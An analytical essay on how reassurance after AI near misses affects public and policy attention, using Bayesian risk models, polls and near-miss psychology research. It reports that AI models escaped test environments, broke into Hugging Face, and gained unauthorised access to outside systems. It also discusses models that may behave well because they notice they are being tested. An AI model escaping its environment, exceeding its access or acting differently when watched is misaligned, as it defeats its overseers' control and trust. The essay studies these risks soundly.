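# Complacency after AI near misses and limited harms: how reassurance affects public and policy attention

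## Near misses, limited harms and the sequence from alarm to reassurance

After an AI system causes a scare or minor damage, alarm often gives way to a statement that the problem is under control, and people may then move on before much has changed. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", and a week later said it had shut down the unreleased model involved and had found nothing else as severe. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed their own security incidents by 10 August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

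The worry that such episodes breed complacency is much older than AI. Researchers have studied this kind of complacency among people who live in the path of hurricanes, among railway workers and in the American space programme. Whether such episodes breed complacency about AI is an open question. Some reassurance is correct, some incidents lead to reform, and many Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them.

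### The reassurance cycle

A reassurance cycle is a repeated sequence of incident, alarm, reassurance and declining attention. The incident is whatever the AI system did, and it may be over before anyone notices. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in about a week late. For the public, the sequence therefore starts when the incident is disclosed.

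Alarm follows when people with some influence treat the event as a sign of something worse. They may be rivals, officials, journalists or employees of the company at fault. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson calling the breach "an important moment for AI safety".

Reassurance is a statement or act by which a company, official or expert conveys that a danger is small, contained or fixed. One announcement may mix these different claims. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had closed the code paths the intruder had used to get in, which is a claim that the weakness was fixed. It also reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models, which is a claim about the breach's extent, but the company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data. Five days later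 its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That may also calm people, but OpenAI's motives have little bearing on whether its models would do the same thing again.

After the reassurance, attention declines. Newspapers run fewer stories, people search for the subject less, and politicians move on. Interest in most news fades anyway, so the timing is only weak evidence that reassurance caused the decline. To show that it did, a researcher would need comparable scares in which nobody offered reassurance, or an experiment.

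The sequence becomes a cycle when another incident occurs. The most useful measurement is the level of attention and protection just before that incident. Two series of incidents can produce equal peaks of alarm even if the lowest levels of attention and protection between peaks fall over time in one series and rise in the other. The 2026 cases are hard to use for this comparison because the July breach and the August disclosures came so close together that attention can hardly have lapsed in between.

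### Near miss, limited harm, false alarm, warning shot

In *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*, Dillon-Merrill defines a near miss as an event in which someone has real reason to expect a disaster and escapes it only by chance. One of the examples is a house that survives a mudslide because of where some trees happened to stand. It would also be a near miss if an AI system that fills in hospital prescriptions entered ten times the right dose and a nurse who happened to know the patient spotted it. It wouldn't be one if a routine check that catches every such error had stopped the prescription, because the hospital would have been protected by a working safeguard rather than by luck. Most real escapes fall between these two cases, so people can take the same one as proof that the system copes (the resilient reading) or as a disaster that almost happened (the vulnerable reading).

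A limited harm is real damage that is far smaller than the catastrophe the same kind of failure could cause. A short circuit that burns one kitchen cupboard is a limited harm, because the same wiring could have burned down the house. The July breach, in which the models reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials, is another example. Forlini points out that a similar breach might hit a bank or a hospital. An event can be both a limited harm and a near miss, because it can do some damage and also come close to doing far more. Anyone who calls an event a near miss should say which disaster almost happened and how close it came.

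Official definitions depend on whether harm has occurred. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" could plausibly lead to such an incident. Under these definitions, a limited harm of these kinds is an incident and a near miss is a hazard. A dangerous flaw that nobody has yet triggered also seems to count as a hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, similarly includes the degree to which a risk has materialised among its seven dimensions of an incident reporting system. In ordinary speech, people call both limited harms and near misses incidents.

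A false alarm is a warning of a harm that does not then occur. In 1996 people in South Carolina evacuated ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Suppose an AI developer warns that its next model will let amateurs break into power stations, and a year after release no amateur has done so. The warning itself may have prevented the break-ins, if the operators believed it and repaired their systems. A false alarm can also be a near miss, as Bertha arguably was for South Carolina, because the first term describes the warning and the second describes the event.

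The meaning of "warning shot" is less settled. In AI debates it usually refers to a non-catastrophic event that people expect to convince others of a larger danger. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term in AI safety writing to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano, and gives the example of an AI system that tries to take over a data centre but fails before it can do significant harm. The page also records a narrower usage that requires mass death or something comparable. EA Forum's *Warning shot* reserves the term for a global catastrophe and uses "warning sign" for anything smaller that raises concern. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines the term more broadly, as a public display of misalignment (an AI system acting on aims its developers did not intend) that falls short of an existential disaster.

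All these versions except the last require an event to affect its audience, which makes the term hard to apply at the time. The writer Gwern, in a comment quoted in the discussion of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, objects that a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, shows how the same event can be a warning shot to some people and hardly one to others. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts that in October 1957 Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", while much of the American public saw a rocket that might one day carry a nuclear warhead.

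### Complacency and the standard it needs

Complacency means giving a risk less attention or protection than the available evidence warrants, so calm that the evidence justifies does not count. Identifying complacency requires comparing how much attention people give a risk with how much they should give it, and only the first is easy to observe.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* collects definitions from psychological research on automation. Under these definitions, a person monitoring an automated system is complacent if they check it less often than some optimal or "normative" rate and perform worse as a result. For a gauge in a control room, an analyst can work out that rate from how often the gauge fails, how much harm a missed failure does and how much effort each glance takes. Without such a rate, calling someone complacent is little more than a reproach. Aerossurance's *Complacency*,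 which discusses the term's use in accident investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's (2000) complaint that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be poor system design.

The same piece describes a case in which the standard is fairly clear. In May 2015, a team of British track workers near Doncaster had a near miss. That morning they had walked back along the line without arranging for trains to stop, and nothing had happened, so after lunch they did it again. The morning's walk gave them almost no information about the afternoon's trains. The piece also describes a proposal by the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones to drop the label "complacency" and ask instead whether people failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and chose to tolerate it. The distinction matters a good deal in politics, because better information would help a legislator who did nothing after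 an AI breach because they underestimated the danger, but not one who judged the danger correctly and thought the drawbacks of acting were too great.

There is no agreed estimate of the danger from AI. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that commentators were wrong to panic about the July breach, and did so because they accepted the industry's story about how powerful its agents are. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics would have raised their estimate of the danger only from 0.10% to 0.25% after escalating warning shots that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. By that standard, someone who starts from 0.10% and goes back to work after hearing of a break-in that injured no one is not complacent, though the same conduct looks reckless to someone who starts from 10%.

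Some charges of complacency can be tested without settling that dispute. If a company promises to fix a particular flaw, outsiders with access can check whether it did. If everyone's attention lapses while the flaw remains, the company has fallen short of its own standard. A drop in headlines is much weaker evidence of complacency, because people may have stopped worrying too early or may have been too worried to begin with.

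### What "attention" can mean

Attention covers five different things, and treating them as one causes much confusion. Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks about a risk. Salience is how prominent the issue is in their minds, as shown by what they name, search for or vote on unprompted. Media coverage is how much journalists publish about it. An issue is on the political agenda when legislators, officials or candidates are debating it. Policy response is what governments then do, from sending letters and holding hearings to enforcing binding rules, and only binding rules oblige a company to behave differently.

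Suppose a dam above a small town springs a leak, engineers plug it, and a year passes. The figures are invented.

| | Before the leak | The week after | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who say the dam worries them | 30% | 75% | 60% |
| Residents who name it as the town's biggest problem | 1% | 40% | 1% |
| Stories a week in the local paper | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Council agenda | nothing | emergency hearing | nothing |
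| Binding rules | none | none | yearly inspection |

In the twelve months after the leak, newspaper coverage of the dam fell sharply. But twice as many residents worry about the dam as before the leak, and a binding rule now requires a yearly inspection, where there was no such rule before. Someone who read only the newspaper would wrongly conclude that the town had forgotten the dam.

The measures diverge because only some of them make issues compete for attention. A resident can report concern about the dam, the school and the paper mill all at once. A question about the biggest problem makes residents choose, so if the mill closes, they may name it instead of the dam even though they think the dam is no safer. Newspapers and council meetings also have limited room. A law stays in force after people stop talking about it, though officials may stop enforcing it.

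American polls from the autumn of 2026 show a similar gap. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. But when Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem, only 1% named the advancement of computers and technology in both August and September, up from less than half a percent in May and June (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*).

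Lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, but it was still some way from becoming law. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, noted that data centres had become prominent in major midterm races and that President Trump had pushed back against slowing AI down. A campaign over data centres puts AI on the political agenda but may do nothing about models that escape their test environments. Public concern about AI also covers different risks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

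### Three rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that each scare that ends without disaster makes the next seem more ordinary, so those in charge relax. In organisations this can lead to normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from a safety standard because no disaster has followed it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI developers now work under the conditions that preceded the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, including production pressure and "false assurance from prior success". The argument relies heavily on analogy with other industries. If the hypothesis is right, precautions should be weaker by the time a later incident of the same size occurs, and that incident should cause less alarm.

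Another hypothesis is that incidents accumulate. No single scare changes much, but each leaves some people more worried than before, and the worry lasts. The headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from September, fits this. The Quinnipiac figures fit it less well, because the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had hardly moved since March, although the July breach fell in between. The two pollsters may have measured different worries. Even a clear rise in concern might have other causes, because incidents were not the only alarming news of 2026. Ortutay and Sanders mention that leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. Evidence for the hypothesis would have to show that concern rose after incidents in particular and did not fall back.

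A third view is that the incident matters much less than what people had prepared beforehand. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* holds that a disaster will rouse only those who already understand what it would mean, and *Preparing for a warning shot* recommends planning responses in advance because a good one is far from guaranteed. If this view applies to legislation, the severity of an incident should be a poor predictor of new laws, and a drafted proposal with politicians willing to sponsor it should be a good one. This is hard to test because people tend to draft proposals where they already expect trouble.

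The three can each be true of different people. Engineers inside a company might get used to near misses while voters grow steadily more anxious and a legislature waits for a bill it can pass. A poll that finds high public concern would then be weak evidence against the claim that developers have become careless, because it would not have measured developers' attitudes.

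## What a near miss should do to an estimate of risk

A near miss is evidence that danger arises, which raises the estimate of risk, but also that the safeguards work, which lowers it. Engineers who relax after a near miss may therefore be making a mistake or reading the evidence correctly.

### Two estimates, one product

The yearly risk of catastrophe is about λ × f, where λ (lambda) is the number of dangerous events expected in a year and f is the chance that the safeguards fail in any one of them. Strictly, the product is the expected number of catastrophes, which is slightly higher than the chance of at least one. A dangerous event might be an AI agent getting out of its test environment, and the safeguard might be a monitoring system meant to cut the agent off before it does irreparable damage.

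Nobody knows λ or f exactly, so an analyst starts with a spread of plausible values for each and revises it as evidence comes in. In an example with invented figures, she describes λ by a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 2, a standard way to express uncertainty about how often something happens. This is roughly like having seen one event in two years, and its mean is the shape divided by the rate, or 0.5. She describes f by a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 4, which is roughly like having seen one failure and four successes, and its mean is one in five, or 0.2. Her starting estimate of the yearly risk is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

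Over the next year, one agent gets out and the monitoring system stops it. She had given the system a one-in-five chance of failing, so avoiding disaster was partly luck. She updates λ by adding one event to the shape and one year to the rate, which makes the mean 2/3, or 0.667. She updates f by adding one success, which makes the mean 1/6, or 0.167. The new risk is 0.111. The safeguards look better, but the overall risk looks slightly worse because her estimate of λ rose by a third while her estimate of f fell by only a sixth.

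Other years would have led her to other answers.

| What happened in the year | Mean of λ | Mean of f | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| One event; safeguards stop it | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| One event; luck averts harm and nothing tests the safeguards | 0.667 | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| One event; safeguards stop it, but she already knew that λ was 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
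| No events | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.067 |
| Five events; safeguards stop them all | 2 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

In the third row, the agent might have escaped on a night when the network happened to be down. The monitoring system was not tested, so f stays at 0.2. If the system had been running and had missed the agent, she should add a failure instead of a success. That would raise the mean of f to 2/6 and λ × f to 0.222, although luck would presumably prevent some of those failures from ending in catastrophe too.

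A near miss lowers the estimate of risk when the analyst already knows how often dangerous events occur (λ). She learns only that the safeguards worked once more, and her estimate falls to 0.083. A quiet year would have left it at 0.10, so the near miss is better news. The estimate would fall even if she didn't know λ perfectly. If her 0.5 came from ten events in twenty years, one more event and one more success would lower her estimate to 0.087. AI developers have no twenty-year record of agents escaping from tests, so a single event can change their estimate of λ a lot. But their safeguards are also new, so they have a lot to learn about f too.

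The quiet year lowers the mean of λ to 1/3 and leaves f unchanged. Five near misses raise the shape to 6 and the rate to 3, so the mean of λ becomes 2, while five more safeguard successes lower f to one in ten. The estimated danger doubles, because dangerous events now seem four times as common and the safeguards seem only half as likely to fail. An engineer who looked only at the safeguards would conclude that the danger had halved. The resilient reading of a near miss relies on f and the vulnerable reading relies mainly on λ, so either can give the wrong answer alone.

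The reasoning so far treats the near miss only as evidence, but a near miss may also change the risk by prompting someone to repair the system. If engineers respond to the single near miss by halving the true chance of failure, the estimate drops from 0.111 to 0.056. How much a repair should lower the estimate depends on how many kinds of event it covers. Closing the particular code path that an intruder used, as Hugging Face did in July, protects against intruders who would have used the same path.

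### Counting the events and crediting the safeguards

The calculation assumes that the analyst knows how many dangerous events there were. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard that can be. Anthropic, which makes Claude, searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude might have reached the internet. By 30 July it had found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

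The count went from three to four because Anthropic looked harder, and its models may have behaved no worse in August than in July. Likewise, a quiet year should lower the estimate of λ by less if nobody searched carefully. A company that improves its monitoring may report more incidents than a careless rival with a higher true rate, so comparing their published counts would mislead.

The four incidents also had a common cause. One outside partner had built all the tests, and a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet while its instructions described a simulation without internet access. Four events with one cause are less informative about λ than four unrelated ones. In the invented example, counting them as one event in a year would give a mean for λ of 0.667, and counting them as four would give 1.667. Neither count is quite right, because the misconfiguration was one mistake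 but Claude still had to break into something each time.

The incidents are even weaker evidence about f. Anthropic ran the models without the cyber safeguards it puts on its released models, as is normal in such tests, so those safeguards can't be credited with preventing a catastrophe in any of the four incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar gap, lasting eleven months until April 2026, in filters that should stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. If nobody obtained such help in those chats, that would be some evidence that contractors seldom ask for it, but no evidence that the filters work.

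### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate of a process that has not yet failed. If the process fails with probability p each time, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% standard, the upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010) applies the rule to a proofreader who has found no typos in 20 pages and can conclude that fewer than 15% of pages contain one. After 200 clean pages, the bound is 1.5%.

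*If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*, a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley, presented the rule to doctors. The paper *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it especially to surgeons, who may otherwise conclude that a technique is safe after a run of successful operations. Thirty operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 10%.

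The rule gives an upper limit, which is a poor substitute for a best estimate. After ten trials without a failure, that limit is 30%. An analyst who began by treating every value of p as equally likely would put the chance of failure on the next trial at about 8%. Another common "know-nothing" starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives 4.5%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that such starting points can conflict, and that a deliberately cautious estimate can lead to a worse decision later. For instance, a hospital choosing between two devices might reject the better one because it had been in use for less time. Winkler and his colleagues recommend basing the starting estimate on everything one knows about the process and being open about doing so.

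The rule's assumptions are a more serious problem for AI. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states that the trials must be independent and the probability must stay the same. Pages by one author come reasonably close to meeting these conditions, but successive AI models don't, because developers build each one to do things the last one couldn't.

Suppose a company has released ten models without a catastrophe. The rule of three puts the risk from each at no more than 30%. But suppose the true risk began at about 0.05% for the first model and doubled with every release, reaching 25% for the tenth. There would still be a 58% chance of ten releases without a catastrophe, so the record would not look unusual. The eleventh model would carry a risk of 50%. The clean record was evidence about the first ten models, most of which were weak.

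Discarding such a record entirely would be an overreaction. If the next model resembles the last, its developer can give the old successes partial weight. The analyst who has seen five near misses now puts λ at 2 and f at 0.1. If she counts each of the five successes as half a success for the next model, f rises to 0.133 and the risk to 0.27. If she thinks the old successes are irrelevant, f returns to 0.2 and the risk to 0.40. (Both risk figures keep λ at 2, though a stronger model might cause more dangerous events or fewer.) Choosing the weight requires knowledge of how the models differ, which the record doesn't contain.

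### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies in part on a record of this kind. The report considers whether the company's models might be misaligned and cause a catastrophe as a result. It claims that experience with earlier models makes severe, undetected misalignment unlikely in the current ones. Its other grounds include tests of the current models and the claim that they are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Anthropic rated the risk as low. The Next Web noted that the company had called it "very low" in February.

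In October the nonprofit evaluator METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their agreement is only partly independent support for Anthropic's rating, because they worked solely from the company's internal version of the report. They also described their review as relatively lightweight.

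When a stronger model is coming, the reason a risk estimate is low matters as much as the estimate itself. For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, it has to attempt something harmful, be capable of carrying it out, and get past the safeguards. Suppose a model makes two such attempts a year, is capable of succeeding in 5% of them, and faces safeguards that stop half of those. The expected number of catastrophes is 2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05 a year, and about 95 years in 100 would pass without one. A successor that made as many attempts and faced the same safeguards, but was capable of succeeding half the time, would cause an expected 0.5 a year. The first model's good record would have given almost no warning of this, because the model was rarely capable enough for its attempts to test the safeguards or cause visible harm.

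If good safeguards or good training had been the main reason for the low risk, more of the reassurance would carry over to later models. Not all of it would, since a more capable model might find ways around the same safeguards, and training that worked on one model might fail on the next. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may notice more often than the company believes that they are being tested. METR (2026) had raised the second problem in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, the record gains a success that the model may not repeat in real use.

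A risk estimate that depends on limited capabilities can at least be checked, because evaluators can measure what a new model can do before its developer puts it into use. But these measurements are getting harder to make. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's capabilities from the results. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread nuanced instructions and prioritised poorly. But by November, METR was less reassuring about newer models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold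 for AI that speeds up AI research.

The October review is a reason to worry less about the July models, but not about the models of 2027, because its reassurance depends on a limit that AI companies are working to remove.

### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

Some failures would leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that survivors' records understate the risk of extinction, because everyone who examines them lives in a world that survived, however likely extinction was.

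Their simplest example concerns a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, which may have reduced humanity to around a thousand people some 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of a thousand planets like Earth, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without one. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, therefore have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their planets' histories, and that ratio grows without limit as the chance of surviving an eruption falls towards zero.

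Ćirković and colleagues extend the example to a series of possible disasters, and the result closely resembles λ × f. If α is the chance that a disaster occurs and β is the chance that it is lethal, the probability that observers exist and can look back on k disasters in N periods is proportional to αᵏ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ(1 − β)ᵏ. The last factor is the chance of surviving all k. The more disasters people have survived, the less plausible a high β becomes, just as each success of the safeguards lowers the estimate of f. If all values of β seem equally likely at first, its mean is 1/2 before any disaster, 1/3 after surviving one and 1/4 after surviving two.

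Ćirković and colleagues apply their argument mainly to natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, whose frequencies scientists estimate from traces on Earth. They note that the distant past holds little information about most man-made dangers. The exception they give is the speculative risk that a particle accelerator might set off a process that destroys the planet. The physicists Hut and Rees had argued that the Earth has already survived about 4.5 billion years of more violent collisions produced by cosmic rays. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. They prefer a later calculation by Tegmark and Bostrom, who used the ages of planets to avoid this problem and put the rate of such events in our galaxy below one per billion years.

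Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that there are catastrophes we could never discover in our past, but denies that this biases estimates made from the historical record. To see how he could be right, suppose that besides the thousand planets where the chance of an eruption is 50%, there are another thousand where it is 5%. You live on one of these two thousand planets and find no trace of an eruption. Of the planets with a clean record, 500 are from the more dangerous group and 950 from the safer one, so you should be 66% confident that yours is from the safer group, which is the same figure you would reach if you ignored selection effects.

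Your survival is evidence that your planet is one of the safe ones, because people survive on 955 of the safe planets and only 550 of the dangerous ones. Someone impressed by the anthropic shadow might object that survival shouldn't count as evidence, since only survivors can ask the question. On that view, you start from even odds as a survivor, and your clean record raises your confidence that your planet is safe only to 52%, because nearly all survivors on both kinds of planet have clean records. Starting from even odds ignores the difference in survival rates. Survivors on the dangerous planets do see records that look too good, but there are fewer of them.

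The disagreement is therefore about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers of probability still dispute. For near misses, the answer changes the size of the update more than its direction. Suppose the catastrophe in the first example is human extinction. The analyst who saw one near miss in a year raised her estimate of the risk from 0.10 to 0.111 by counting everything she knew, including that she was still alive. If she leaves out her survival, the same calculation gives 0.136. After a quiet year, her estimate would fall to 0.067 if she counts her survival and to 0.080 if she doesn't.

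## How individuals interpret a near miss

In experiments published since 2008, people who learned of a near miss that had done no damage tended to feel safer, and to take more risk, than people who had not learned of one. Most of this work comes from Robin Dillon (who also publishes as Dillon-Merrill) and Catherine Tinsley, both of Georgetown University, and their colleagues.

### Judging a decision by its result

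In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version participants read.

In *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen describe a scenario in which a manager under time pressure skips an investigation into a possible design flaw in an unmanned spacecraft. In the successful version, nothing goes wrong. In the near-miss version, the flaw causes a problem soon after launch, but the spacecraft can keep sending data because of a lucky alignment with the sun. In the failure version, the alignment is unlucky and the mission loses the spacecraft.

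Participants rated the manager about as well after the near miss as after the success, but significantly differently after the failure. These ratings are hard to defend as judgements of the manager, because the manager who had the near miss made the same decisions as the one who failed and ran into the same flaw. The outcomes differed only because of the position of the sun. Participants who read about the near miss also knew that the flaw the manager had decided not to investigate was real, while those who read about the success did not. There may still have been a small difference between the near-miss and success ratings, so the experiment doesn't prove that participants ignored the flaw altogether, but they gave it much less weight than the final result.

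Lenience towards a manager is different from complacency about the next launch. Dillon and Tinsley worry that when nobody holds a manager to account for a near miss, both the manager and the organisation lose a chance to learn. Tinsley has since written that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. That observation is based only on cases that ended in disaster, so it doesn't show how many near misses had no disaster after them.

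### The stated risk and the felt risk

In Dillon and Tinsley's second set of experiments, participants took the risk themselves. They operated a simulated rover day by day and had to weigh progress against possible damage to its wheels. Everyone saw the same data on wheel failures, as the screens in the supplement show, but one group also saw a final paragraph about near misses. The students had payoffs at stake.

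Participants who read the extra paragraph were more willing to choose the riskier option. Their reasoning could have been sound. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator thinks a wheel has a 20% chance of failing on each drive through rough conditions, then learns that the rover has come through three such drives. If her estimate rests on the equivalent of about five drives of evidence, the three successes should lower it to about 12.5%. If it rests on fifty drives, they should lower it to about 19%. If she already knows the exact chance, her estimate shouldn't change at all.

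Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this explanation didn't account for the results. People's sense of risk had fallen, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability that the wheel would fail. An operator could still put that probability at one in five but feel that the drive was safer than she had felt before, and she based her choice on that feeling. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that people work out statistical risk by following rules, while felt risk comes from associations, and that a drive that ended well gives people a pleasant association with driving.

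The gap between stated and felt risk would explain why someone can quote a risk statistic correctly and then act as though the risk were lower. It also makes the behaviour harder to excuse, since a person with reason to think the danger has shrunk should give a lower estimate when asked.

The same pattern appeared when the subject was people's own homes. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people with information about a past near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. Expertise did not protect them. The effect held for members of the public and for people with a specific interest in risk and natural disasters, and Newswise, which carried the press release, reported that some participants in the near-miss group chose no insurance at all. (What real households do about flood insurance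 in the years after a flood is a separate question, about fading attention.)

In their second study, Dillon and her colleagues asked participants to decide whether to evacuate before a hurricane, and varied the stated probability of damage. Near-miss information still had a strong effect. If participants had used the near miss only because they did not know the probability, they should not have needed it once they were told. But they might have distrusted the number, as people do with storm forecasts.

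The 2008 experiments give more direct evidence about felt risk, because Dillon and Tinsley examined it separately from the calculated probability. The more cautious 2011 conclusion is that, after a near miss, people made decisions "consistent with a perception that the situation is less risky". Even in the 2008 experiments, participants may have decided to drive the rover before they judged the risk, which would have given them a motive to report that driving felt safe.

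### What exactly feels smaller

Researchers have given different accounts of how a near miss changes people's thinking. Dillon writes in *Close encounters*, a summary for people who work on disasters, that a near miss probably changes how dangerous the consequences seem, through its effect on memory, but not how likely people judge the event to be. The press release for the 2011 studies, however, quotes her saying that good outcomes "may come to be seen as more of a sure thing", which sounds more like a change in perceived likelihood.

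Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes the effect to base-rate neglect, the tendency to focus on the details of one case and neglect the general statistics. On this account, a homeowner knows what hurricanes do to wooden houses in general but thinks mainly of her own house, which survived last hurricane season. Kirshner predicted that people thinking concretely would be more prone to this than people thinking abstractly, and tested this in four studies.

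In Kirshner's first study, people who tended to think more abstractly gave worse ratings to a project manager responsible for a near miss. That was only a correlation, so in the second study Kirshner prompted some participants to think abstractly and others to think concretely. Those prompted to think concretely rated the manager more highly. In the third study, which covered personal decisions about natural disasters, Kirshner found evidence that base-rate neglect was the mechanism. In the fourth, Kirshner found that the effect extended to how distant in time the near miss was.

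Kirshner did not co-author the earlier experiments, so these results give them some independent support. The results are also evidence that the effect depends on a state of mind that an experimenter can change in a few minutes, so it probably varies a good deal in ordinary life.

The accounts lead to different advice. If a near miss makes the consequences seem milder, an official should describe what a direct hit would do to a house. If people are neglecting base rates, it would be better to tell them how houses like theirs have fared in many storms. Repeating the probability of the next storm may not help in either case, since participants in the 2011 hurricane study were given the probability.

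### Learning from description and from experience

Psychologists have found a related difference between people who read the odds of a gamble and people who learn them by trial. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig and colleagues (2004) gave two groups the same gambles. One group read the probabilities, while the other could sample outcomes by pressing two buttons on a screen as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted.

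One of the choices was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average (an expected loss of 3.2 points). Among people who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned by pressing buttons. People tend to give a rare event more weight than its probability warrants when they read about it, and less when they learn from their own experience.

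Small samples are a large part of the reason, since the typical participant pressed the buttons only about 15 times in all. Someone who presses the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss, and may reasonably conclude that the button is harmless. Participants also gave more weight to recent outcomes than to early ones. Psychologists have since disputed how much of the gap remains when everyone sees a representative sample.

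Near misses should help with this problem because they make a rare danger visible more often. Suppose that a shortcut in a factory ends in disaster 5% of the time and in a near miss 15% of the time. After ten shortcuts, 60% of workers will have had no disaster, but only 11% will have had neither a disaster nor a near miss. The first sign of trouble is three times as likely to be a near miss as a disaster, so workers who treat near misses as warnings have a good chance of learning about the danger before a disaster happens. If they count near misses as successes instead, 60% of them will see a spotless record after ten shortcuts.

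However, the experiments on near misses mostly rely on descriptions. Participants in the hurricane studies read about a near miss rather than living through one. The gap that Hertwig and his colleagues found between description and experience therefore can't be the main cause of what Dillon and Tinsley saw, but it is a reason to expect that people who live through repeated near misses would underrate the danger even more than people who read about one.

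### The same event read in two ways

In 2016, thieves tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh Bank by sending fraudulent payment instructions. A Deutsche Bank employee noticed that one instruction misspelled "foundation" as "fandation" and asked about it. According to *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026), the query exposed the fraud and prevented about $850–870 million in further losses.

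People can interpret this near miss as a sign of resilience, because an attentive person in the banking system was in the right place to notice the thief's spelling mistake. They can also interpret it as a sign of vulnerability, because the safety of hundreds of millions of dollars depended on the thief making that mistake. Both interpretations are accurate, so a speaker could leave an audience with either one without lying.

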